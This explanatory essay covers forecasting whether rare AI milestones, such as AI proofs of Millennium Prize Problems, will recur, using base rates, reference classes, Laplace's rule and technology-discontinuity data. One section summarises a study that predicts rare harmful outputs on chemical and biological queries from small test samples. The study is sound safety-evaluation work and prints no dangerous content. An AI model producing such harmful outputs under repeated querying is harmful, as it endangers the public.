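# Forecasting whether rare AI milestones will happen again from historical base rates

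## Base rates, reference classes and rare AI milestones

Forecasters often estimate the chance of an event by counting how often similar events have happened before. Insurers price car insurance this way, using records of thousands of past accidents. It is harder to forecast whether a milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) will happen again, because the milestones people most want to forecast have often happened only once or twice. Examples include a system solving a famous open problem or beating the old record on a test by several times the usual margin.

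One such question is whether AI will solve another Millennium Prize Problem within a year. The Clay Mathematics Institute published a list of seven unsolved problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002 and 2003. AI systems solved two more in 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. The journalist 陳 (2026) reports in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* that, of the four that remain, OpenAI has proved half of the Yang–Mills problem and the other three are mostly untouched.

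A *base rate* is how often an event has happened among comparable past cases, per case or per unit of time. The *reference class* is the set of past cases the forecaster judges comparable. For example, one of the Millennium Prize Problems was solved in the 26 years from 2000 to 2025, so the base rate for that class is about 4% a year.

A forecast from historical base rates takes the *outside view*, which starts from the record of similar cases and ignores what is special about this one. The *inside view* starts from the details of the case. Both terms go back to Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), who argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They also argued that the inside view produces overoptimistic forecasts because it is anchored on plans and scenarios.

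For the Millennium question, the inside view would include how much of Yang–Mills is left to prove, what the companies' unreleased models can do, and news such as Palazzolo's September story, *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* (2026). Anyone relying on that story would have expected the next complete proof to come from OpenAI, but it came from a mathematician at Anthropic, a rival company, working with its model Claude. Still, the story was a much better guide to the autumn than the base rate of 4% a year. The usual advice is to use both views in a fixed order. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for AI forecasting agents, includes instructions to set the base rate first and then weigh the specifics, so that a vivid but unrepresentative story does not dominate.

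"Outside view" has since become a loose term. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed eight different things people meant by it, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and finding a claim too weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and objected that the other uses borrow credibility from the practice of counting cases. A later reviewer of the essay disagreed with giving up the term, and found the broad distinction useful even when people stretch it. Kokotajlo also distinguished reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and weaker similarities. This distinction is hard to draw for rare AI milestones, since a "class" may contain only three cases.

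A forecast also depends on what counts as solving a problem, which forecasters define in a written rule called the *resolution criterion*. The institute pays only after a solution has been formally published for at least two years and mathematicians have accepted it, as 陳 notes. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute ties that acceptance to human understanding, and expects that reaching such understanding of the computer-checked Riemann proof will be arduous. The probability that AI will have earned a Millennium *prize* by December 2027 is therefore very nearly 0%, whatever happens in mathematics, but whether a computer will have checked another complete proof by then is highly uncertain.

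### Absolute and relative milestones

An *absolute milestone* is a fixed level of performance, such as a gold-medal score in a mathematics olympiad. A *relative milestone* is a feat measured against the rest of the field or the past trend, such as the largest jump ever in a benchmark record, or the longest time one model has stayed the best.

Sprinting has both milestones that many people repeat and records that stand for years. Jim Hines ran 100 meters in under ten seconds in 1968, and well over a hundred men have done it since. In 2009, Usain Bolt cut the world record by 0.11 seconds, the biggest cut since electronic timing began. Steinhardt's forecasting course notes, *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), include a practice question on whether anyone would beat Bolt's time by the end of 2024, and nobody did.

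AI capabilities follow the pattern of the ten-second barrier in the 100 metres, but the repeats come sooner. A developer that has built a system with some ability normally keeps that ability in its next system. Competitors learn that it is possible, which itself helps them considerably, and computing gets cheaper. A result that made headlines becomes ordinary. The question of whether it will "happen again" therefore becomes how long the second and third systems will take, and the useful data are the delays between first and later arrivals in earlier cases.

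None of this makes a relative milestone more likely. When every laboratory improves, the standard for a record lead or a record jump rises too, and a test on which the best score is already 95% has no room for a large jump. Such milestones can stay rare however good the systems become. For these milestones, "will it happen again?" is a question about frequency, and a base rate is the natural place to start.

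The Millennium problems fit neither description neatly. A proof is an absolute and permanent milestone, so "another" means a different problem from a list that gets shorter each time. The rate would probably fall if AI solved the easier problems first, but a problem's reputation for difficulty has been a poor guide to the order. Some months before AI solved its second Millennium problem, Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* (2026) had described that problem as so unapproachable that most serious mathematicians would never try it.

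### One event, many classes

The 4% figure came from one choice of reference class, and another choice gives a much higher figure. Six of the seven problems were open at the beginning of 2026, and AI solved two of them, or one in three, during the year. If each of the remaining four has the same one-in-three chance of being solved over the next year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is solved is about 80%. Both estimates use accurate counts, but they differ by a factor of twenty, and nothing in the arithmetic shows which to prefer.

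Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Hájek (2007) explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem arises because we can classify the same event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Many philosophers had treated this as a defect only of frequentism, which identifies probabilities with frequencies. Hájek argued that rival theories have versions of the problem too, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. If he is right, a forecaster cannot avoid the problem by saying that the number was only a personal judgment.

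Sometimes the choice of reference class hardly matters. In November 2021 Steinhardt asked how likely it was that Joe Biden would still be president on November 1, 2024. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 (84%) had lasted the full four years. Biden had already served 288 days, and excluding the five presidents who had left office by that point in their terms raised the figure to 92%. Actuarial tables for a man of 78 gave 85%. Steinhardt also added up separate estimates of the risk of natural death, assassination, resignation or impeachment, and the end of the office itself, which again left an 84% chance. Biden was still president on that date, but all of these methods had rated that likely, so the outcome does little to show which was best.

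His other example is a forecast that went badly wrong. An article before the 2016 election gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning. Its author had put Trump in a class of candidates who are good with the media but, "let's be real, could never be president." No such candidate had ever won, so the base rate was 0%, which the author raised to 3% because Trump was polling strongly. The problem is that the definition of the class already contains the forecast. Anyone who in August 2026 had put the Riemann hypothesis in a class of "problems too deep for machines" would have made the same mistake. The opposite mistake is now more tempting. A class of "famous problems that AI companies have announced results on" will show a very high success rate, because companies have more reason to announce a proof than a failed attempt. This is a *selection effect*, a bias that comes from counting cases chosen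 for being striking.

Steinhardt recommends using the simplest reference class available and adjusting it only for factors that are obviously important and objective, such as age in a forecast about a president, or else averaging over many ways of drawing the class so that no single set of choices dominates. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for one individual case. Rare AI milestones come more or less one at a time, so these tools don't solve the problem for them.

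### When nothing in the past is similar

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class, so governments have no justified probability to act on. They concede that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", which they judge by how closely the process behind the forecast event resembles the process behind past ones. For coin tosses, the match is almost perfect. Estimates for car accidents might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. Geopolitical events are harder to classify. A Greek exit from the euro, an example they take from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Extinction from AI resembles past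 events far less. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any information about whether anybody will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

A good track record also does little to show that a forecaster's very low probabilities are accurate. Two forecasters could be identical except that one never goes below 1%, even for events whose true chance is one in a million. With a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better.

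The blogger Scott Alexander defended assigning probabilities to such events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argued that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%, and that almost everyone rejects that answer because they do know something. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, which supports a low starting estimate. That estimate is not the final figure, because AI is more dangerous than a typical technology. Alexander still considers a probability the clearest way to state an opinion, even a tentative one.

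Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Alexander's position than they seem. They mention his argument and largely agree that unique events can have probabilities, but they deny that these particular probabilities are good enough to justify burdensome policy.

A rough reference class can still leave a wide range of forecasts. Tom Davidson used this approach to forecast artificial general intelligence, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost, in Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* (2021). According to a later review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), his central estimates range from the 2030s to mid-century, depending largely on what counts as one "trial" and how fast research inputs grow. The review describes the method as useful mainly as a check,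 since detailed models of AI progress may all share the same errors and a base rate from technology in general probably does not.

A good track record can also make a base rate look more reliable than it is. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that predicting "no change" scores well until the change happens. For example, anyone who predicted each year that no AI would solve a Millennium problem had a perfect record until September 2026. Sempere, a forecaster, still thinks abandoning forecasts for scenario planning could be worse, and asks for better historical datasets on AI.

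The objection seems right for extinction, where there are no past cases and the proposed substitutes share little with the process in question. It is much weaker for a record jump on a benchmark, because there are hundreds of previous records on similar tests, and the recent ones came from much the same process of laboratories training and testing models. The Millennium problems are roughly similar to the Greek exit, with a handful of past cases and several defensible reference classes.

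Narayanan and Kapoor call forecasts of AI milestones "more achievable and meaningful" because these are no longer unique or rare events. The milestones considered here are rare, so that reasoning only partly applies to them. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about the fine print of forecasting questions applies too. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus about human–machine parity before 2040 stood at 96%. They agreed with that figure because the question defined parity by graduate exams, but they thought policymakers could learn very little from it.

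### Scale and era

If accuracy depends on how similar the past and present processes are, then the 4% base rate failed because it describes human mathematicians working over a quarter of a century. Historical counts like this need two adjustments before forecasters can learn much about the present from them.

*Scale* is the amount of opportunity for the event, including the number of attempts, the money available and the number of competitors. OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents over 88 hours for Navier–Stokes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). If all of them ran throughout, that is about a century of continuous work. *Era* is the change in what a single attempt can achieve as the technology improves. Scientific American reported that when a team at Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026,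 the model quickly gave up, and by November Anthropic had the proof.

The effects of more attempts and better models are hard to separate in practice because the same money pays for both. A forecaster who adjusts fully for each may count the effect of that money twice. These adjustments also don't always raise the estimate. More competitors make it more likely that somebody will set a record by a huge margin, but they also make it harder for any one model to stay in front.

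## Turning a few past cases into a probability

The base rate of 4% a year for the Millennium problems comes from a single solution. A second solution before 2026 would have doubled the rate, and no solutions would have made it 0%, even though an event that has never happened can still be possible. Statisticians usually combine small counts with a *prior*, a set of beliefs about how likely the event is, formed before looking at the record. With only one or two cases, the prior has a large effect on the estimate.

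### Laplace's rule

In the 18th century Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, p, and took every value of p between 0 and 1 to be equally plausible at the start. After s successes in n trials, each value of p gets a weight proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s), which is how probable that record would be if p were the true value. The weighted average of p is the chance of success on the next trial:

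(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The result is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then dividing successes by trials. If each calendar year is a trial, the Millennium problems had one success in 26 trials, so the chance of a solution in 2026 was 2/28, or 7.1%. AI had solved none of them before 2026, so the chance of a solution by AI that year was 1/28, or 3.6%.

Laplace's rule assumes a constant probability and trials that don't affect each other, and AI research fits neither assumption well. The rule's prior is also a problem, because it gives a probability of 50% before any trials. As *Base Rates and Reference Classes* points out, this would have meant even odds that the first US president would resign.

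*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), an Open Philanthropy report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), starts from the same rule. AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance in the 16 years to 2036. Davidson rejected the 20% figure as too high because the same prior implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten.

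### The rule of three

A record of no successes can be used to set an upper bound on an event's probability without choosing a prior. If the event has probability p on each trial, the chance that it doesn't happen in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any larger p would have made this record less than 5% likely, so 3/n is an upper 95% confidence bound.

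*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting new kinds of operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using it for more than 30 patients. AI has not solved a Millennium problem in 26 years, so the rule gives an upper bound of 11.5% a year, and the exact calculation gives 10.9%.

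People sometimes treat the bound as a forecast. When a side effect turns up only after a drug goes on sale, regulators advise using the rule of three to decide how common to call it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more frequent than it is.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example in which radiologists give 167 patients a new contrast agent and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old agent caused serious reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and there was no reason to expect the new one to be twelve times worse. With a prior centered on the old agent's rate, the chance of a reaction in the next patient is 0.022%, about 80 times lower than the bound.

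Using a cautious upper bound as an estimate can make another risk look too small. Winkler and two fellow statisticians give an example from a screening program for a rare metabolic disorder. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive, after about 13,000 correct negative results in the same program. Using the rule of three's bound as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at just under 2%. Their best estimate of the false-positive rate was lower, at 1 in 14,000, which raised her chance to 5.3%. They therefore recommend using all the available information and reporting the full range of uncertainty. For AI milestones, 3/n can help rule out high rates under past conditions, but it is a poor estimate of what will happen next.

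### Counting events over time

Calendar years are awkward trials because a year can contain two solutions, as 2026 did. It is more natural to count k events over an exposure T and assume that they arrive independently at a constant rate, λ. The number of events then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of no event in a further exposure t is e^(−λt).

The forecaster doesn't know λ, so the prior has to cover a range of rates. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ). It works roughly as if the forecaster had already seen a events in b units of exposure. Observing k events in exposure T simply adds to both numbers, giving a gamma distribution with parameters a + k and b + T. Averaging e^(−λt) over this distribution gives the chance of no further event, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one:

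1 − ((T + b) / (T + b + t))^(k + a)

For the Millennium problems at the end of 2025, k = 1, T = 26 years and t = 1 year. With b = 0 and a = 0, the chance of another solution within a year is 1 − 26/27, or about 3.7%. Adding half an imaginary event (a = ½) raises the chance by about half, to 1 − (26/27)^1.5, or about 5.5%.

Both priors are standard. Setting a = 0 spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 a year is as plausible as one between 0.1 and 1. Setting a = ½ gives the Jeffreys prior, which puts less weight on very low rates. Setting a = 1 gives a probability of 7.3%, close to Laplace's. The choice would matter much less with more data: for ten events in 26 years, a = 0 gives 31.4% and a = ½ gives 32.7%.

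Over longer periods, uncertainty about the rate also matters. If the rate were known to be one event per 26 years, the chance of at least one more in the next 26 years would be 63%. The formula with a = 0 gives 50% because it allows for the possibility that the true rate is much lower and the one solution was lucky.

A forecaster with relevant knowledge can do better than a default prior. Davidson cites an investigation by the research group AI Impacts, which found that an unsolved notable mathematical conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. At that rate, seven problems would produce about one solution every 24 years. Using that as the prior, with a = 1 and b = 24, gives a 3.9% chance of another Millennium solution within a year. The conjectures in that sample were not chosen for difficulty, so even this estimate may have been too high for human mathematicians.

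The formula gives the chance of an event but not its size. Forecasting a record jump on a benchmark also requires knowing how the sizes of past records are distributed.

### The start date and the unit of trial

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists in an imaginary region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial, and Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance of another decade without an earthquake. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%.

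Two forecasters who divide the same record into decades and into years start with different beliefs. A uniform prior for each decade gives a 1/2 chance of a quiet decade before any data, while a uniform prior for each year gives only 1/11. Sevilla and Erdil solve this by putting the prior on the rate of events per unit of time and choosing one for which changing the unit doesn't affect the result. This is the gamma prior with a = 0 and b = 0. To handle records with no events, they add one imaginary event. After k events in T years, their recommended chance of no event in the next t years is therefore (T / (T + t))^(k + 1).

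The choice of start date also affects the count. If the record starts at the first known event, it is certain to contain that event, so Sevilla and Erdil leave it out. One of their examples forecasts an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile within 7.5 years, based on three such earthquakes in the roughly 12 years since February 2010. This example uses the prior with a = 0 and b = 0 and no imaginary event, so leaving out the first earthquake gives an exponent of 2 and a 62% chance of another. Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. With the 14 earthquakes since 1906, the two methods give much closer results, 56% and 60%.

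The Millennium record starts in 2000 because the Clay institute published its list then, so Perelman's proof counts in full. Starting in 1904, when Henri Poincaré posed his conjecture, would add 96 years without a solution. The institute chose only problems that were still unsolved in 2000, so those years were certain to be empty and are no evidence of how hard the problems are to solve after 2000.

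Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. Both warnings often apply to AI milestones, which may depend on systems that are only a year or two old.

Davidson started from the second warning. His *semi-informative priors* replace Laplace's 50% for the first trial with a lower figure based on reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build. If the first-year probability is 1/N and the prior contains one imaginary success, the probability for the next year after n failed years is 1/(N + n). His preferred value of 1/300 fell to 1/364 after 64 years without success, which gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule.

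The next table gives his results for different start dates.

| First-year probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

Counting failures from 1956 instead of 2000 hardly matters when the first-year probability is low, because someone who expected to wait centuries learns little from 44 more years of failure. Those years matter a lot to someone who expected quick success, so that person has to decide whether they really count.

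### Counting attempts instead of years

Ten thousand AI agents can make far more attempts in a year than a few mathematicians, so the number of attempts may be a better measure of exposure than the number of years. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance over 1,000 attempts and near certainty over 10,000.

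An estimate that treats attempts as independent is too high if they tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the problem requires an idea the model can't produce, in which case every attempt fails. Otherwise, each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts is only about 10%, and more attempts barely raise it. Copies of one model have the same training and many of the same blind spots, so they could realistically fail for the same reason. It helps to use different models or to give the copies different approaches.

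Differences in the attempts' probabilities of success are less of a problem. If the attempts are independent and their probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is never lower than the simple formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives when p is the average of those probabilities. A few unusually promising attempts can account for most of the chance of success.

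Later attempts may also be worth less than earlier ones. When Davidson kept Laplace's prior but changed the trial from a calendar year to a year of one researcher's work, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 20% to 71%. He preferred to count each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years as a trial, partly because new ideas may get harder to find as a field advances. With his own prior instead of Laplace's, this gave about 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to train a system gave about 15%.

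Davidson averaged the different versions, which avoids counting the same money twice, as researchers and as computing. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and only 20% by 2100. The later review gives his central dates as the 2030s to mid-century, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

### A test of extrapolating from few attempts to many

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tests whether a small sample of queries that produced no harmful output from a language model can predict harmful output in a much larger sample. For example, a developer might test a model on 1,000 queries before release and see no harmful answers, but users will then send it billions of queries.

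The researchers measured each query's *elicitation probability* rather than just recording whether the query worked. This probability is how often the model would give the harmful output if someone sent the same query repeatedly. Many queries that seemed to fail had a small but nonzero probability. They wanted to know how high the largest probability would be in a bigger sample of queries.

The researchers expected each tenfold increase in the number of queries to divide the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant. Suppose the highest probability is one in 100 million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four, so the pattern predicts one in 100 among 10,000 queries and one in ten among 100,000. The researchers fitted this pattern to only the ten highest values in each small sample.

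For the main test, a model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, the researchers used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They compared their method with a simpler one that fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the sample, including the typical ones.

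The main method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. Across all settings, though, its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Typical queries were a poor guide to extreme ones. The bell-curve method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

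Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answered up to 500,000 queries once each. As the product formula implies, this chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

A smaller experiment was closer to real use. It counted any answer containing a key term as a success, and estimated the probabilities by sampling Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers many times. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether some query would work more than half the time.

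The results support extrapolating to more attempts when the system and the kind of attempt stay the same. Jones and colleagues drew their small and large samples from the same source, and the larger was at most about a thousand times the size of the smaller. They did not test what happens when users change their approach. A forecast about next year's AI usually involves a new model as well as more attempts. The method also requires a probability that measures how close each failed attempt came to success, which is rarely available for a failed proof of a famous conjecture.

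### Giving old years less weight

A participant in the online discussion *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objected that the rule suits AI poorly because improving technology presumably makes success increasingly likely. Forecasters can allow for this by giving older years less weight than recent ones.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 gives each year from 2000 to 2012 a quarter of the weight of each year from 2013 to 2025. The 26 years of exposure then count as 13 × ¼ + 13 = 16.25 years. With one event and a = ½, the chance of another Millennium Prize Problem being solved within a year rises from 5.5% to 8.6%.

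But Perelman's proof came in the older period, and whether to reduce its weight too depends on why the older years count for less. If they contained less opportunity, because fewer people were trying or their tools were weaker, the proof should still count as a whole event. If they are just a less reliable guide to the present, it should count as a quarter of an event, and the chance falls to 4.4%. The reason for using the weights can therefore determine whether they raise or lower the forecast.

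Davidson applied the opportunity argument to ancient years, which contained little technological progress. Nearly 7,000 years passed without AGI between 5000 BC and 1956, but weighting them by population, economic growth or technological progress reduced them to the equivalent of 139 to 220 modern years. With a first-year probability of 1/100, the weighting raised the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 0.22% to between 4% and 5%.

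Both 4.4% and 8.6% would have made two solutions in 2026 seem unlikely. Forecasters can't learn much about a new kind of solver by changing the weights of past years in which it had no successes. They need other evidence about the new systems, such as their results on easier problems.

### Clusters and shrinking pools

The gamma–Poisson formula also assumes that one event doesn't make another more or less likely. This is often false for AI milestones, which tend to arrive in clusters. A new model may reach several milestones at once, and its success shows competitors what is possible.

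Suppose a type of milestone happens once every five years on average. If the milestones are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 18%. If they always come in pairs a few weeks apart, a pair arrives only once every ten years on average, and the chance falls to 9.5%. But once the first of a pair has arrived, the second is almost certain to follow within weeks.

Clustering therefore affects both how many events to count and when to expect the next one. Two events in 26 years give a 9.0% chance of another within a year if a = ½. If both came from the same advance, counting them as one gives a more accurate estimate of how often such advances happen and lowers the chance to 5.5%. But if the advance is recent and its effects are still spreading, the chance of another event in the next few months may be much higher than either figure.

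A fixed list of problems has the opposite tendency, because the easier ones are usually solved first. Suppose that of six open problems, two each have a 60% chance of being solved within a year, two have a 10% chance each and two have a 5% chance each. AI solves the two easiest in the first year. A forecaster who knows only that it solved two out of six might give each remaining problem a one-in-three chance, which implies an 80% chance of at least one more solution next year, when the true chance is 27%.

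The 80% estimate for the Millennium problems used the same arithmetic, so it depends on the remaining four being no harder for AI than the two it solved. Better models could offset much of the difference in difficulty. In the imaginary example, tripling the chance of solving each remaining problem would raise the chance of at least one solution from 27% to 65%.

Two solutions in quick succession can mean that more will soon follow, or that the easiest problems on the list have already been solved. Forecasters can't tell which from the count alone. Partial progress on the remaining problems can help, because if more solutions are coming soon, some partial progress should appear well before the next complete proof.

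## Large sudden jumps in the history of technology

Most AI benchmarks are only a few years old, so a long record of sudden progress has to come from other technologies. The research group AI Impacts collected past jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) to inform expectations about AI, including whether progress might jump as AI approaches human ability. The investigation covers ships, bridges, explosives, superconductors and much else, with some trends going back thousands of years. The group uses *discontinuity* for a single advance that takes a measure of performance far above the level expected from the earlier trend.

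### Measuring a jump in years

The size of a discontinuity is the number of years by which the progress came early. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. For a trend that rises in a straight line, the formula is

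(new value − last value) / (progress per year) − years since the last value

For exponential growth, the first term becomes ln(new value / last value) divided by the yearly growth rate. For example, HMS Warrior, an iron-hulled warship of 1860, had 47% more cargo capacity than the largest Royal Navy ship of the year before. The navy's largest ships had been growing by about half a percent a year, so an increase of this size would normally have taken 78 years. It took one year, so the Warrior was a 77-year discontinuity.

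This unit can be used to compare technologies as different as bridges and bombs. It also excludes delayed progress, so a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once has a discontinuity of zero.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity *large* if it is worth at least 100 years of progress and *moderate* if it is worth between 10 and 100. It calls a discontinuity *robust* if a researcher judged it to be a clear break from an established trend. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that a new point often misses the best-guess line because the earlier data were sparse or noisy. For instance, the group's figures for European book production come at intervals of 50 or 100 years, so a point 100 years ahead of the line is not very surprising.

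### How often a jump repeats

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, each equal to at least ten years of progress. Only ten events produced the fourteen that were both large and robust. The jump to nuclear weapons, for example, equaled about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive.

Twelve of the 38 trends had a large robust discontinuity, and only two of those had more than one. The repeat rate is therefore 2/12, or 17%. It was 20% among trends that the group had searched thoroughly enough to find a second one. Other definitions give very different rates:

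| Type of discontinuity | Trends with at least one | Trends with two or more | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (ten years or more) | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Large | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| Robust | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Large and robust | 12 | 2 | 17% |

Most trends that jumped once jumped again, but the second jump was rarely robust. This is partly a result of the definition, because a first jump can make the trend so uncertain that a second one can't clearly break it. The tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to grow from 5 meters to 13 before the Pyramid of Djoser, built in Egypt around 2650 BC, reached 62.5 meters. The Meidum pyramid followed soon afterwards and was another large jump by the group's calculation. But Grace (2020), one of the investigation's main authors, judged it not robust because it was unclear how the trend should continue after Djoser.

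Faster progress after a jump also makes it harder for the next one to qualify. The highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a new ceramic superconductor appeared in 1987, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward. A sudden improvement of 41 kelvin would equal 100 years of progress at the old rate but only about seven at the new one.

Two repeats are very little evidence. One more would have made the rate 25%, and one fewer would have made it 8%. Even if the 12 trends were independent, an exact 95% confidence interval would run from 2% to 48%. They are not independent, since a single ship, the SS Great Eastern, caused the jumps in both cargo capacity and weight.

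Both measures that jumped twice were speeds for crossing the Atlantic. Telegraph cables laid in 1858 and 1866 each caused a jump in the speed of sending a short message. The first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919 and the first intercontinental ballistic missile in 1957 each caused a jump in the speed of carrying a military payload.

People who knew about planes and rockets had better evidence than a repeat rate for predicting jumps in the speed of Atlantic crossings. The Wright brothers' first plane, in 1903, was about as fast as an ocean liner but could fly only a few hundred feet. By the time planes could cover the 1,600 miles across the Atlantic, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. A ballistic missile can't cross the Atlantic unless it travels at roughly 7,000 knots, so the first one to cross was bound to be far faster than any plane. Grace points out that someone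 watching rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

### Rates per year and per record

The 17% covers whatever part of each trend's history the researchers had data for, often a century or more, so it is not a yearly chance. On average, AI Impacts found 0.001 large robust discontinuities per trend per year, or 0.002 in trends that had at least one. These discontinuities made up 1.4% of new data points, or 4.9% in trends that had at least one, but accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend.

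The rate per year and the rate per data point give very different forecasts for AI. If a benchmark gets a new record every month, the chance of a large robust jump in the next year is 0.2% at a rate of 0.002 a year, but 45% at 4.9% per record. The historical trends typically went a decade or more between data points, so they are no guide to what happens when records arrive every month. A monthly record is probably a much smaller step than a new longest bridge, which makes the 45% hard to believe.

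The higher rates, 0.002 and 4.9%, also include the first jump in each trend. A first jump is not evidence about repeats, just as the first earthquake is not in Sevilla and Erdil's Chilean example. Only two of the 14 large robust discontinuities came after an earlier one in the same trend.

### Why 32% is an upper bound

AI Impacts found large robust jumps in 12 of 38 trends (32%), but this can't be taken as the rate for all technologies because the researchers were looking for jumps. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. From about 90 suggestions, they picked cases that seemed likely to be discontinuous and had usable data. They wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they happen, and did not try to measure how common they are across technology.

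The group therefore treats 32% as a loose upper bound. The bound is loose partly because the group studied only a short period of some trends and may have missed jumps outside that period.

Searching for jumps can also make them seem too rare. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written before the investigation was finished, reported only about five verified discontinuities of more than ten years and called the base rate "extremely low". Grace later concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought. She had thought they were rare because many of the early suggestions turned out not to be discontinuous. Later suggestions were better, and the researchers also found jumps where they weren't particularly looking for them.

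### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection effect by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about discontinuities. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and used his own judgment to decide that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called the jumps in 12 of the 50 technologies (24%) "big", including those in aviation, printing, radar and nuclear weapons.

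He guessed that a more thorough investigation would show that a third of the 12 were large and robust. That would be four out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. AI Impacts had already studied eight of his 50 technologies and found large robust discontinuities in three. His guess was therefore reasonable, although eight cases are too few to test it properly.

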